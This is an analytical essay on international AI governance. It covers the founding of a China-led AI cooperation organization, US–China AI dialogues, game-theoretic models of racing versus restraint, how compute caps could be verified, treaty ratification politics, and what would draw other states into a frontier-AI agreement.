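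China objects to being left out. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle", and by then China had founded its own group.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, names China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. These make up at least 28 of the 29 signatories, so almost every Western country stayed out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave the organization some standing beyond its membership.

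The founding agreement requires very little of its members. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), it sets up an independent organisation, guided by the purposes of the UN Charter, to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". The newspaper's summary mentions no inspections or limits on what members may build. China's foreign ministry has presented the organisation as a response to the hopes of the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) and as a way to close the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

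A country with no frontier AI gives up almost nothing by joining, so even a small chance of help is reason enough. It might get training, cheap computing or a say in rules that richer countries would otherwise write without it. Joining also pleases China, a major lender and trading partner for many of these governments.

It is less clear that members will get anything outsiders can't. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, so a country can use them without joining the organisation. If China reserved chips or data centres for members, that would be the kind of treaty-contingent benefit Herzog describes, and China could withhold it from a member that broke a future rule. So far China has made only general promises.

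### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without a joint result. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already said this about its own weapons in 2022, together with Britain and France. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had an obvious reason to want a computer to make the decision, so they gave up little by agreeing. The promise would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to examine nuclear command systems, which are among the most secret things either country has.

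When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which match closely except for the name of the talks. China calls them the "AI Dialogue", while the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", only because Trump dislikes the term AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

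An incident channel requires little trust and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI system in one country broke into networks in the other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. But a channel helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

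Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is much broader than the 2024 statement, because it covers every military use of AI. How much the two countries would have to change depends on what "involved" means. Some ships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. Neither country has to change anything if switching the gun on counts as involvement, but both would have to give up a useful defence if a person must approve each shot. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that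 neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be hard to check in any case, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

### Low cost, material benefit or alliance?

Under these agreements, no state has yet accepted a burdensome limit on its own AI and let others verify its compliance. The agreements are closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which gained many members without verification, than to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

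All of these agreements required little of the governments that joined. That helps to explain why so many signed something, but not why they signed different things. Joining the Shanghai organisation would have required almost nothing of the United States, and signing the 2025 Paris declaration even less. Because none of the agreements was demanding, we also can't tell from the record how many signatories would drop out if more were required of them. About 60 countries signed the vague Paris text of 2025 and only nine the more specific one of 2026, which may be a hint, but the two meetings may not have invited the same governments.

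Material benefits probably mattered to some states. Poorer countries hope for Chinese help, and the Gulf states want American chips. But these benefits are either uncertain or available without joining, so they look more like a reason to stay friendly with a great power than a reward for membership.

Alliance, loosely defined, fits the lists of signatories best. Britain and Japan signed the European convention, the San Francisco Declaration and the 2026 Paris Declaration. Apart from China, the Shanghai signatories that Stan names are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and none is listed as a Pax Silica member in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). India is the clearest exception. It has no defence pact with the United States and has bought Russian weapons for decades, but it signed the San Francisco Declaration. The United States wants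 India as a counterweight to China, as it did when it won India an exemption from nuclear export rules in 2008. Alliance may also explain less than it appears to, because the organisers decide whom to invite, and a list of ten signatories doesn't show which other governments would have signed if asked.

The only AI texts that both the United States and China have signed are the vaguest ones, namely the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and their bilateral statements. At most one of them has signed any given agreement that is more detailed. Each might refuse a demanding agreement that also bound the other, but no one has yet offered both of them one.

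## Whether the United States and China would accept limits on advanced AI

Nobody has offered the United States and China a demanding AI agreement, so researchers have to estimate how the two governments would respond. Most compare what a government could expect from an agreement with what it could expect from a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

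### What a leader would have to believe

Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 2 and losing it is worth 0. A race also carries a chance d of a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an AI system that nobody can control, which is worth 0 to both. A government that puts its chance of winning at p prefers the agreement if

1 ≥ 2p(1 − d).

Rivals that each have a 50% chance of winning the race accept the agreement however small the danger, d, is. A leader with an 80% chance accepts only if d is at least 37.5%. The laggard accepts readily because its expected payoff from racing is at most 0.4.

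The leader would be easier to persuade if the terms favored it. If the agreement were worth 1.3 to the leader and 0.7 to the laggard, the leader would accept once d reached about 19%, and the laggard would still do better than if it raced. For example, the laggard might let the leader run more chips, much as Japan let Britain and the United States keep more battleships in 1922.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much a government values winning. The table shows the lowest chance of catastrophe at which a government would accept an equal agreement.

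| Value of winning | 50% chance of winning | 65% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Any | Any | 17% |
| 2 | Any | 23% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 49% | 58% |
| 5 | 60% | 69% | 75% |

The two governments may also disagree about who is winning. With winning worth 2 again, suppose both think the United States has an 80% chance of winning. Together they then expect at most 2 from racing, which is what the agreement offers, so some division of the benefits would suit both. But if China puts its own chance at 50% while the United States still puts its own at 80%, together they expect 2.6(1 − d) from racing, and no division satisfies both unless d is at least 23%. Such disagreements are likely because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities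 are often unreliable.

China may see an agreement with equal terms as unequal, because a freeze on development would leave it behind. Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up. If a freeze were worth only 0.3 to China, China would need to put the danger at 25% or more before accepting, even if its chance of winning were just 20%.

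### Why the published models disagree

The example simplifies a model by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how their owners had used them, or block forbidden uses. They use the model mainly to examine whether a member would cheat. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a member complies unless cheating first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning.

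Aarne and Petrie treat joining as the same game between unequal players, and they think a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join. With the values in their own example, it would narrowly refuse, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.08. It would join if the risk were slightly higher or the laggard made a small concession. They admit that their model unrealistically treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If losing were worth 0.5 in the earlier example, equal rivals would join only if the risk reached 20%, and the leader only if it reached 41%.

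Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about restraint. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the developers lost control of a system that could defeat any army, their own country would be in danger too. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, which makes the race a trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt.

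That conclusion depends on how likely a government thinks these dangers are. In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Given these estimates, a government that cares only about its own survival would build superintelligence.

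A model from the research organisation RAND produces both kinds of game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between careful and rushed development of AI that can replace people in most mental work. A is the value of developing it first, B the value of coming second, and c the cost to both countries if either one rushes. A careful country facing one that rushes has a chance x of still coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

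(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and x is 0.25. A country that rushes while the other is careful then has an expected gain of 2. If c is 1, each country will rush whatever the other does. If c is 3, each would rather be careful as long as the other is, but both will still rush if neither trusts the other to be careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, for companies as well as countries, a catastrophe that would hurt everyone equally drops out of each competitor's calculation, so racing remains rational even when it is likely to end badly. In the RAND model, this is true only if the other side is already rushing, because both countries then suffer the harm, c, whether or not the second one rushes too. If the other side is being careful, a country that rushes brings the harm on itself. To stop racing,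 the American government would therefore have to believe both that superintelligence is dangerous and that China would hold back.

Equality between rivals can make an agreement easier to join but harder to keep. In the worked example, equal rivals are the easiest to satisfy, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that they are the most likely to race. The results differ because the paper's model has each government decide separately whether to pause. Cutting corners on safety is most tempting when the race is close, because it is then most likely to change who wins.

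Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development that becomes harder to maintain over time. Two countries stop development but keep accumulating chips, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. A follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to overtake the leader if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years in. As this warning time shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and no agreement would hold. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but they suggest that a long pause would need cheaper monitoring.

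Much of the disagreement between these models comes from their assumptions about danger and the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, while Gan's main scenario assumes 75% for unrestrained development. If winning is worth 2, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse an equal agreement when the risk is 5% or 15% and accept it when the risk is 75%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, instead disputes the value of winning and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

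President Trump's public statements suggest that he values winning highly and expects to win, a combination that makes an agreement least attractive. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is ahead and will stay there. They think China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race might provoke it to do so. Public statements are weak evidence of what either government would accept in private, since a leader who wants better terms has reason to sound confident. The two governments have agreed to hold regular talks on AI, so neither has ruled out cooperation.

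### An agreement with an end date

A government may accept a limit that lasts a few years even if it would refuse a permanent one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that signatories may use to train an AI system. It assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, and that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

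The agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would work out what evidence of safety should allow members to raise the cap. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

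A member could leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke intends this for cases where an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members should have time to respond. But the same clause would give China only four months' warning if the United States decided to leave, and the United States would start with a seven-month lead.

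With a fixed term, states give up less by joining, particularly the leader, which can still race later. But a fixed term also weakens reciprocity. Abraham and colleagues point out that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma breaks down if both sides know which round will be the last. Finke sees a similar danger that companies would spend the final months preparing to expand as soon as the limits ended. The possibility of an extension reduces these problems only if both governments think it is likely.

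Finke expects governments that see a greater danger in advanced AI to accept more intrusion, as many did when they let nuclear inspectors in. Governments that doubt the danger would care more about being able to leave an agreement.

### Is AI too hard to monitor?

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail even if both sides want limits, because of two obstacles they call "insurmountable". Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from the outside, with any difference hidden in their code, so inspectors would have to examine how they work. But AI will also be part of so many weapons and products that governments will fear what else an inspector might learn.

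They proposed an alternative two years later, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. Making military AI recognisable could make later limits easier to check, but it would not restrict how capable AI becomes, and a state could hide a military system by leaving the markings off.

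Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but think superintelligence is different. With current methods, building it would require the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and the economy would not yet depend on it. Governments could count chips and monitor construction and electricity use without learning much about ordinary AI products.

Arms control between two rivals has often started with observation from outside, such as by satellite. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied the compliance rules of 33 treaties. Ten clauses protected satellites and similar national monitoring from interference, and all ten were in treaties between two parties.

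A cap on the computing power used to train AI becomes less useful as AI becomes more efficient. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that better algorithms can produce a more capable system from the same computing power, so a training run could stay under the cap and still produce the kind of system the cap was meant to prevent. A model can also gain abilities by computing for longer when it answers, without more training. Members would have to keep revising the cap, and a government might hesitate to sign without knowing how much it would later have to give up.

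A government could also try to hide a data centre or split one training run among many sites. Katzke and Futerman concede that limits would be harder to enforce if superintelligence could be trained across scattered sites or with far less computing power. A government deciding whether to join would have to judge how much cheating it might miss and whether it could catch up after discovering it.

The transparency–security trade-off may be the hardest problem. A single data centre can serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley writes that monitors might check the size of a training run by asking how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing. The answers could reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, and how its best laboratory works. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military computing away from the sites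 where companies train their largest models, but that wouldn't protect the laboratory's secrets. Better AI could worsen the problem, because it could extract more from records that seemed harmless when a government handed them over.

The chips that Aarne and Petrie propose might report only whether a training run had stayed within the rules. But the United States and China would each be wary of a chip the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each country could build its own security processor and have the chip shut down if the two processors gave different results. Both countries would still have to trust the casing that protected the processors.

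Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is convincing for drones, software and most other military AI, but probably too pessimistic about very large training runs. A modest first step, which Daley analyses, would be for each country to declare such runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without capping them. This would reduce the risk of surprise while letting both countries continue their training runs. It would suit them if neither expected a short lead to last, but a country that was ahead and hoped for a decisive breakthrough would lose by giving warning of it.

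### Approval in Washington and Beijing

An AI treaty would need the approval of 67 of the 100 US senators. Alternatively, a 1961 law lets a president accept militarily significant limits on American armaments if Congress authorises them by ordinary legislation, as it did for the missile limits in SALT I. It is unclear whether the law would apply to a cap on private companies' training runs, though Congress would probably have to pass a law anyway to make companies obey the cap.

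A president could instead make a political promise without any vote, but the next president could drop it. A ratified treaty is not much safer for China. In 1972 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve a treaty limiting missile defences, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later without asking the Senate.

Doubts about monitoring would give opponents of AI limits their best argument. Daley describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. American critics correctly pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, though it was unclear how easily anyone could do this. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

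Senators could treat every imaginable hidden data centre in the same way. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. An opponent of the agreement could accurately say that two out of three attempts to cheat would succeed under the same system. If the Senate then demanded more intrusive inspections, China would have more reason to refuse.

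Limits have some public support in the United States. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Agreeing with that principle is easier than accepting a particular treaty with China.

AI companies are divided over whether to slow down. Unlike the chemical firms that lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would bear much of the cost of joining an agreement. Even so, Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would favour a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. According to Rendall and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for action to speed up American innovation and slow rivals.

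The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but it does not overrule the Communist Party's leadership. The armed forces and security services could still object in private to letting foreigners monitor data centres, and outsiders would learn little about the dispute. Xi Jinping leads both the party and the armed forces, so his promise might be more dependable than an American president's while he remains in power, but his successor might not keep it.

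China has sometimes waited for the United States before completing a ratification. The Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but China completed ratification only after the US Senate's vote the following April. Neither country has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. If China treated an AI agreement the same way, the Senate's decision would also affect whether China ratified, and senators would have to vote before knowing whether China was bound. To reduce the risk of binding only the United States, the two governments could have the agreement take effect only when they exchanged ratifications, as the United States and Russia did with New START in February 2011.

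## What would bring other states into an AI agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI computing power but not the factories that make the chips. The research organisation Epoch AI credits the United States with 72% of the AI computing power that countries have acquired since 2022, and 78% for the first half of 2026, as 何 reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has about 10% (18% by number of chips), and all other countries together have less than a fifth. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

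### What joining would cost each kind of state

| States | Examples | Cost of joining | Gain from staying out | Likely inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan | Lost sales, inspectors in factories | Sales that members refuse to make | Secure orders, a say in the rules |
| Hosts of large data centres | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Inspectors in data centres, fewer customers | Business from companies avoiding the limits | A reliable supply of chips |
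| States with capable AI developers | France, Canada | The chance to catch up | A possible lead while others hold back | Access to the best models, a say in the rules |
| States with none of these | Most countries | A future option | Little at present | Cheap AI services, money, training |

Some countries belong in more than one row. South Korea, for example, makes memory chips and is planning large data centres.

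Suppliers have the most bargaining power, because members could not replace them for years, but they also depend on the members. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a supplier that stayed out would risk losing its main customers. A limit on training could also reduce demand for chips even if every country joined, and suppliers might want guaranteed orders in return. The Netherlands and Japan found chip controls easier to accept when competing suppliers also gave up sales, which is a reason to sign up all the main suppliers together.

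States that host data centres depend on imported chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of planned data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, compared with a projected 21 gigawatts for Europe in 2031. Some of these plans will probably fail. *The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and finds that speed matters more to investors than energy prices or tax breaks. Quick approval of chip orders could therefore be worth more to a host state than a subsidy.

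States with capable developers have the most reason to free-ride. If the United States and China agreed to hold back, France would benefit from their restraint whether or not it joined, and its own companies could use the time to catch up. France might also resent rules that the two leading countries had written to suit themselves, as it resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty until it joined in 1992. Countries without chips, large data centres or leading developers would give up much less by joining, and 29 governments have already joined China's AI organisation in return for little more than promises of help.

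### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Smaller runs above 10^22 would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Members would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility.

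The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The council would act by consensus, and each of its members could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The council would approve challenge inspections and could amend the treaty for all members. Ordinary members could recommend amendments but not vote on them. But the council's members would pay the regular budget.

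Joining would give states access to hardware. The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips to members and refuse sales to outsiders. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get, even for members, because the council would have to approve each transfer. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

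The draft also provides for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against any state that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

Scher and colleagues include the rest of the world in their agreement because they think a deal between only the United States and China would not last. They estimate that China would catch up with the United States about six months after an American pause, and that the next closest country would catch up with both in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the current frontier, not for building superintelligence. They expect nearly every other state to join once the United States and China lead the effort.

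That expectation is plausible for the Gulf states, which can't fill their data centres without foreign chips. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so members could renew the threat to withhold them. Enforcement would have gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled to China through Malaysia. But hiding thousands of chips in one place is harder than smuggling them in small batches.

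The draft is less attractive to states that would host hardware. A host would have to put billions of dollars of hardware under rules that two foreign governments could change without its vote, and it could not take the hardware with it if it left. The penalty for leaving helps keep members in, but it also gives governments more reason never to join. The council could offer important states a seat, but giving each new member a veto would make it harder to act quickly.

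Military threats would also work badly against India, France or Russia, which have nuclear weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack and then cheated, so a threat that makes a state join may not make it comply.

Taiwan is a special case because China claims the island and would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although it isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement could cover Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan might still not trust a council on which China had a veto.

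### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme in which whether countries join would depend more on markets than on the two leading powers. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws and regulators met common safety standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

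Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A United Nations agency audits each country's system for overseeing air safety, and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short. Similarly, national regulators would license AI companies. Foreign inspectors would see fewer of a laboratory's secrets than under the draft treaty, which would ease the transparency–security trade-off. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them instead of building a large regulator of their own.

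Governments often fail to punish violators because each would rather another government did it. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with violators would risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledge that if a few important markets then left, others could follow.

Suppose certification costs a country 40 units a year, and its AI companies earn 30 from American customers, 25 from Chinese ones and 20 from European ones. If all three markets require certification, the country would lose 75 by staying out, so it certifies. If the United States drops the requirement, the country would lose 45 by staying out, so certification is still barely worthwhile. If China then drops it too, the country would lose only 20 and has no financial reason to remain.

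The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but cannot easily tell which AI model designed a car part or wrote a piece of software. A country cut off from foreign AI services can still download a capable Chinese model.

Chinese chips are a weaker way around the restrictions for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Outsiders could not rely on Huawei for large projects, though it might supply enough for a few small ones. China would have a reason to supply other holdouts if it stayed out of the agreement, but if it joined, its chips would fall under the same restrictions and outsiders would have almost no other source of chips.

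Countries' AI rules have also developed differently since 2023. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the rules mostly cover the same subjects but differ in which models they apply to. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define which models are covered, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. Certification could allow different laws that achieve the same result, but countries would still have to agree on which models needed a licence. Treaty proposals differ too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found suggested thresholds for regulation between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

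A larger gap is that Trager and colleagues leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. They hope civilian rules could be a testing ground for military ones. Until such rules exist, the government of a certified country could still run a dangerous project itself.

### Paying states with AI

Benefit sharing would give states a positive reason to join. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) considers sharing the means of developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Leading states could make any of these conditional on following safety rules. The paper compares this to the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which offered civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit weapons. But civilian nuclear aid helped India towards a bomb, and sharing AI could carry a similar risk.

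Chips and training are most useful to a country that wants its own AI industry, but they may spread the capability the agreement is supposed to limit. In the earlier example of a race worth 2 to the winner, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning readily accepted an agreement worth 1. If shared chips raised its chance to 50%, racing could be worth as much to it as the agreement. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing narrows the gap and can draw a country into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

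Access to finished systems is safer if the models run on monitored computers outside the customer's country, because the supplier can check how customers use them and cut off any who break the rules. But Dennis and colleagues note that such access may be redundant if AI spreads through ordinary markets anyway. A freeze on development would make access a weaker incentive. Outsiders who had downloaded a good model before the freeze would fall no further behind, because members would have no better models to withhold. The computing power needed to run existing models would then be worth more than access to the models themselves.

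Giving other states money doesn't spread AI capability directly, although their governments could spend it on chips. But getting rich countries to pay is difficult. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. AI companies have promised to spread the benefits of AI widely, but their shareholders may object to giving away profits.

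A supplier that can withdraw a benefit can use it to coerce the recipient. If a country closed its own AI programme in return for cheap foreign services, the supplier might later threaten to cut them off unless the country voted its way on an unrelated matter. Dennis and colleagues warn about both broken promises and coercion. An AI agreement could exchange benefits for restraint in stages, as Ukraine did when it gave up warheads in return for fuel, but a country with no AI programme would have little to withhold if the supplier stopped delivering.

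Researchers have suggested sharing the benefits of AI among states while restricting access to the dangerous work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that many states join a moratorium and share the benefits of a single international laboratory, with only carefully selected people working on its most advanced research. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines payments and technology transfer with rules against spreading dangerous capabilities. These designs limit the security risk, but they may disappoint the governments that most want their own AI industry.

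### Companies that can move

Andersson Sundén and colleagues doubt how far the arms control record applies to AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with weaker rules. They point out that Meta withheld a model from the European Union and that dozens of companies asked the EU in 2025 to delay its AI Act. But neither example shows a company moving its research abroad. Withholding a product means giving up customers, and asking for a delay is ordinary lobbying.

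A developer that moved abroad would still need chips, electricity and skilled staff. It can move its legal headquarters quickly, but a data centre for the largest training runs takes much longer to build. If the agreement bound both the company's home country and the country where its chips were, moving the headquarters would not free it from the rules. Researchers can move more easily than data centres, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

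The danger is greater if governments compete to attract companies. Like the suppliers in an export control group, each government could gain by relaxing its rules while the others kept theirs, even if all would be safer with strict rules. Members can reduce this temptation by withholding chips from countries with lax rules, but only while those countries still need the members' chips.

### When one outsider is enough to defeat an agreement

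In Barrett's model, each additional country's restraint produces some benefit. That may not hold for a ban on a technology that could cause a global catastrophe, because one successful project anywhere could defeat the ban. The number of countries that must take part would then depend on how many could build the technology.

Suppose each capable country has a 1% chance of defying the ban in a given year, independently of the others. With five capable countries, there is a 95% chance that none defies it. With 50, the chance falls to 61%, and with 190, to 15%. An agreement that works well among a few countries can therefore become unreliable as more countries acquire the means to break it.

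The largest AI projects are, for now, concentrated in a few countries. More than 60 very large AI data centres were built or under construction worldwide in July (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*). An agreement among a few states could cover most of them if the chip suppliers also took part.

That concentration may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given system by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that would take 16 H100 chips two years today would take the same chips about nine days four years from now. The draft treaty would not require anyone to declare a group of chips that small.

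That is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms. This restriction needs more member countries than a limit on chips does, because a researcher in one non-member country could publish a method that everyone could use. It would also be harder to check, since the work may need little equipment.

The last country outside an AI agreement would have a strong bargaining position. If 20 members each gained 10 units of benefit from an agreement that one outsider could ruin, they would rather pay the outsider up to 200 units in total than lose the agreement. But paying one holdout would encourage members to threaten to leave.

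### Counting states or counting computing power

Negotiators would have to decide how many states must ratify an AI agreement before it takes effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states. With the same rule, an AI agreement could take effect without the United States, China or any country with much computing power. Its members might feel safer even though the agreement had changed almost nothing about frontier AI.

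An AI agreement could instead follow the Montreal Protocol's example and count each country's share of the world's computing power, but the result would depend on whose figures the negotiators used. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan, who puts the American share of computing capacity at 46% and the Chinese share at 21%. These figures may cover more than AI chips.

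| Rule for taking effect | With Epoch AI's shares (US 72%, China 10%) | With Wu's shares (US 46%, China 21%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any 65 states | Neither country is needed | Neither country is needed |
| States with two-thirds of computing power | The United States is enough alone | The United States is needed, China is not |
| States with 80% | The United States is needed, China is not | Both are needed |
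| States with 95% | Both are needed | Both are needed |

An 80% threshold would give China a veto according to Wu's figures but not Epoch AI's, so the two governments would have a reason to argue about which figures to use. They would also have to decide whether to count an American-owned data centre in Malaysia as Malaysian or American. Counting by location makes more sense if the host government must admit the inspectors.

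A rule based on shares of computing power would also give almost no weight to Taiwan or the Netherlands, which supply much more of the technology than they use. Negotiators could also require a few essential suppliers to join by name, but each could then delay the agreement, as the listed states have delayed the test-ban treaty. The rule could instead require states that together hold most of the chipmaking capacity, which would avoid some of that risk, but no group of states would reach a majority without Taiwan's factories.

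Even if members hold a high percentage of the world's AI computing power, they may leave too much outside the agreement. Stanford HAI puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that continued for two years, outsiders with a constant 5% share would go from the equivalent of about 0.9 million H100s to 9.3 million, more than half of today's world total. A percentage could determine when the agreement starts, but members would need an absolute limit on outsiders' chips to keep it effective.
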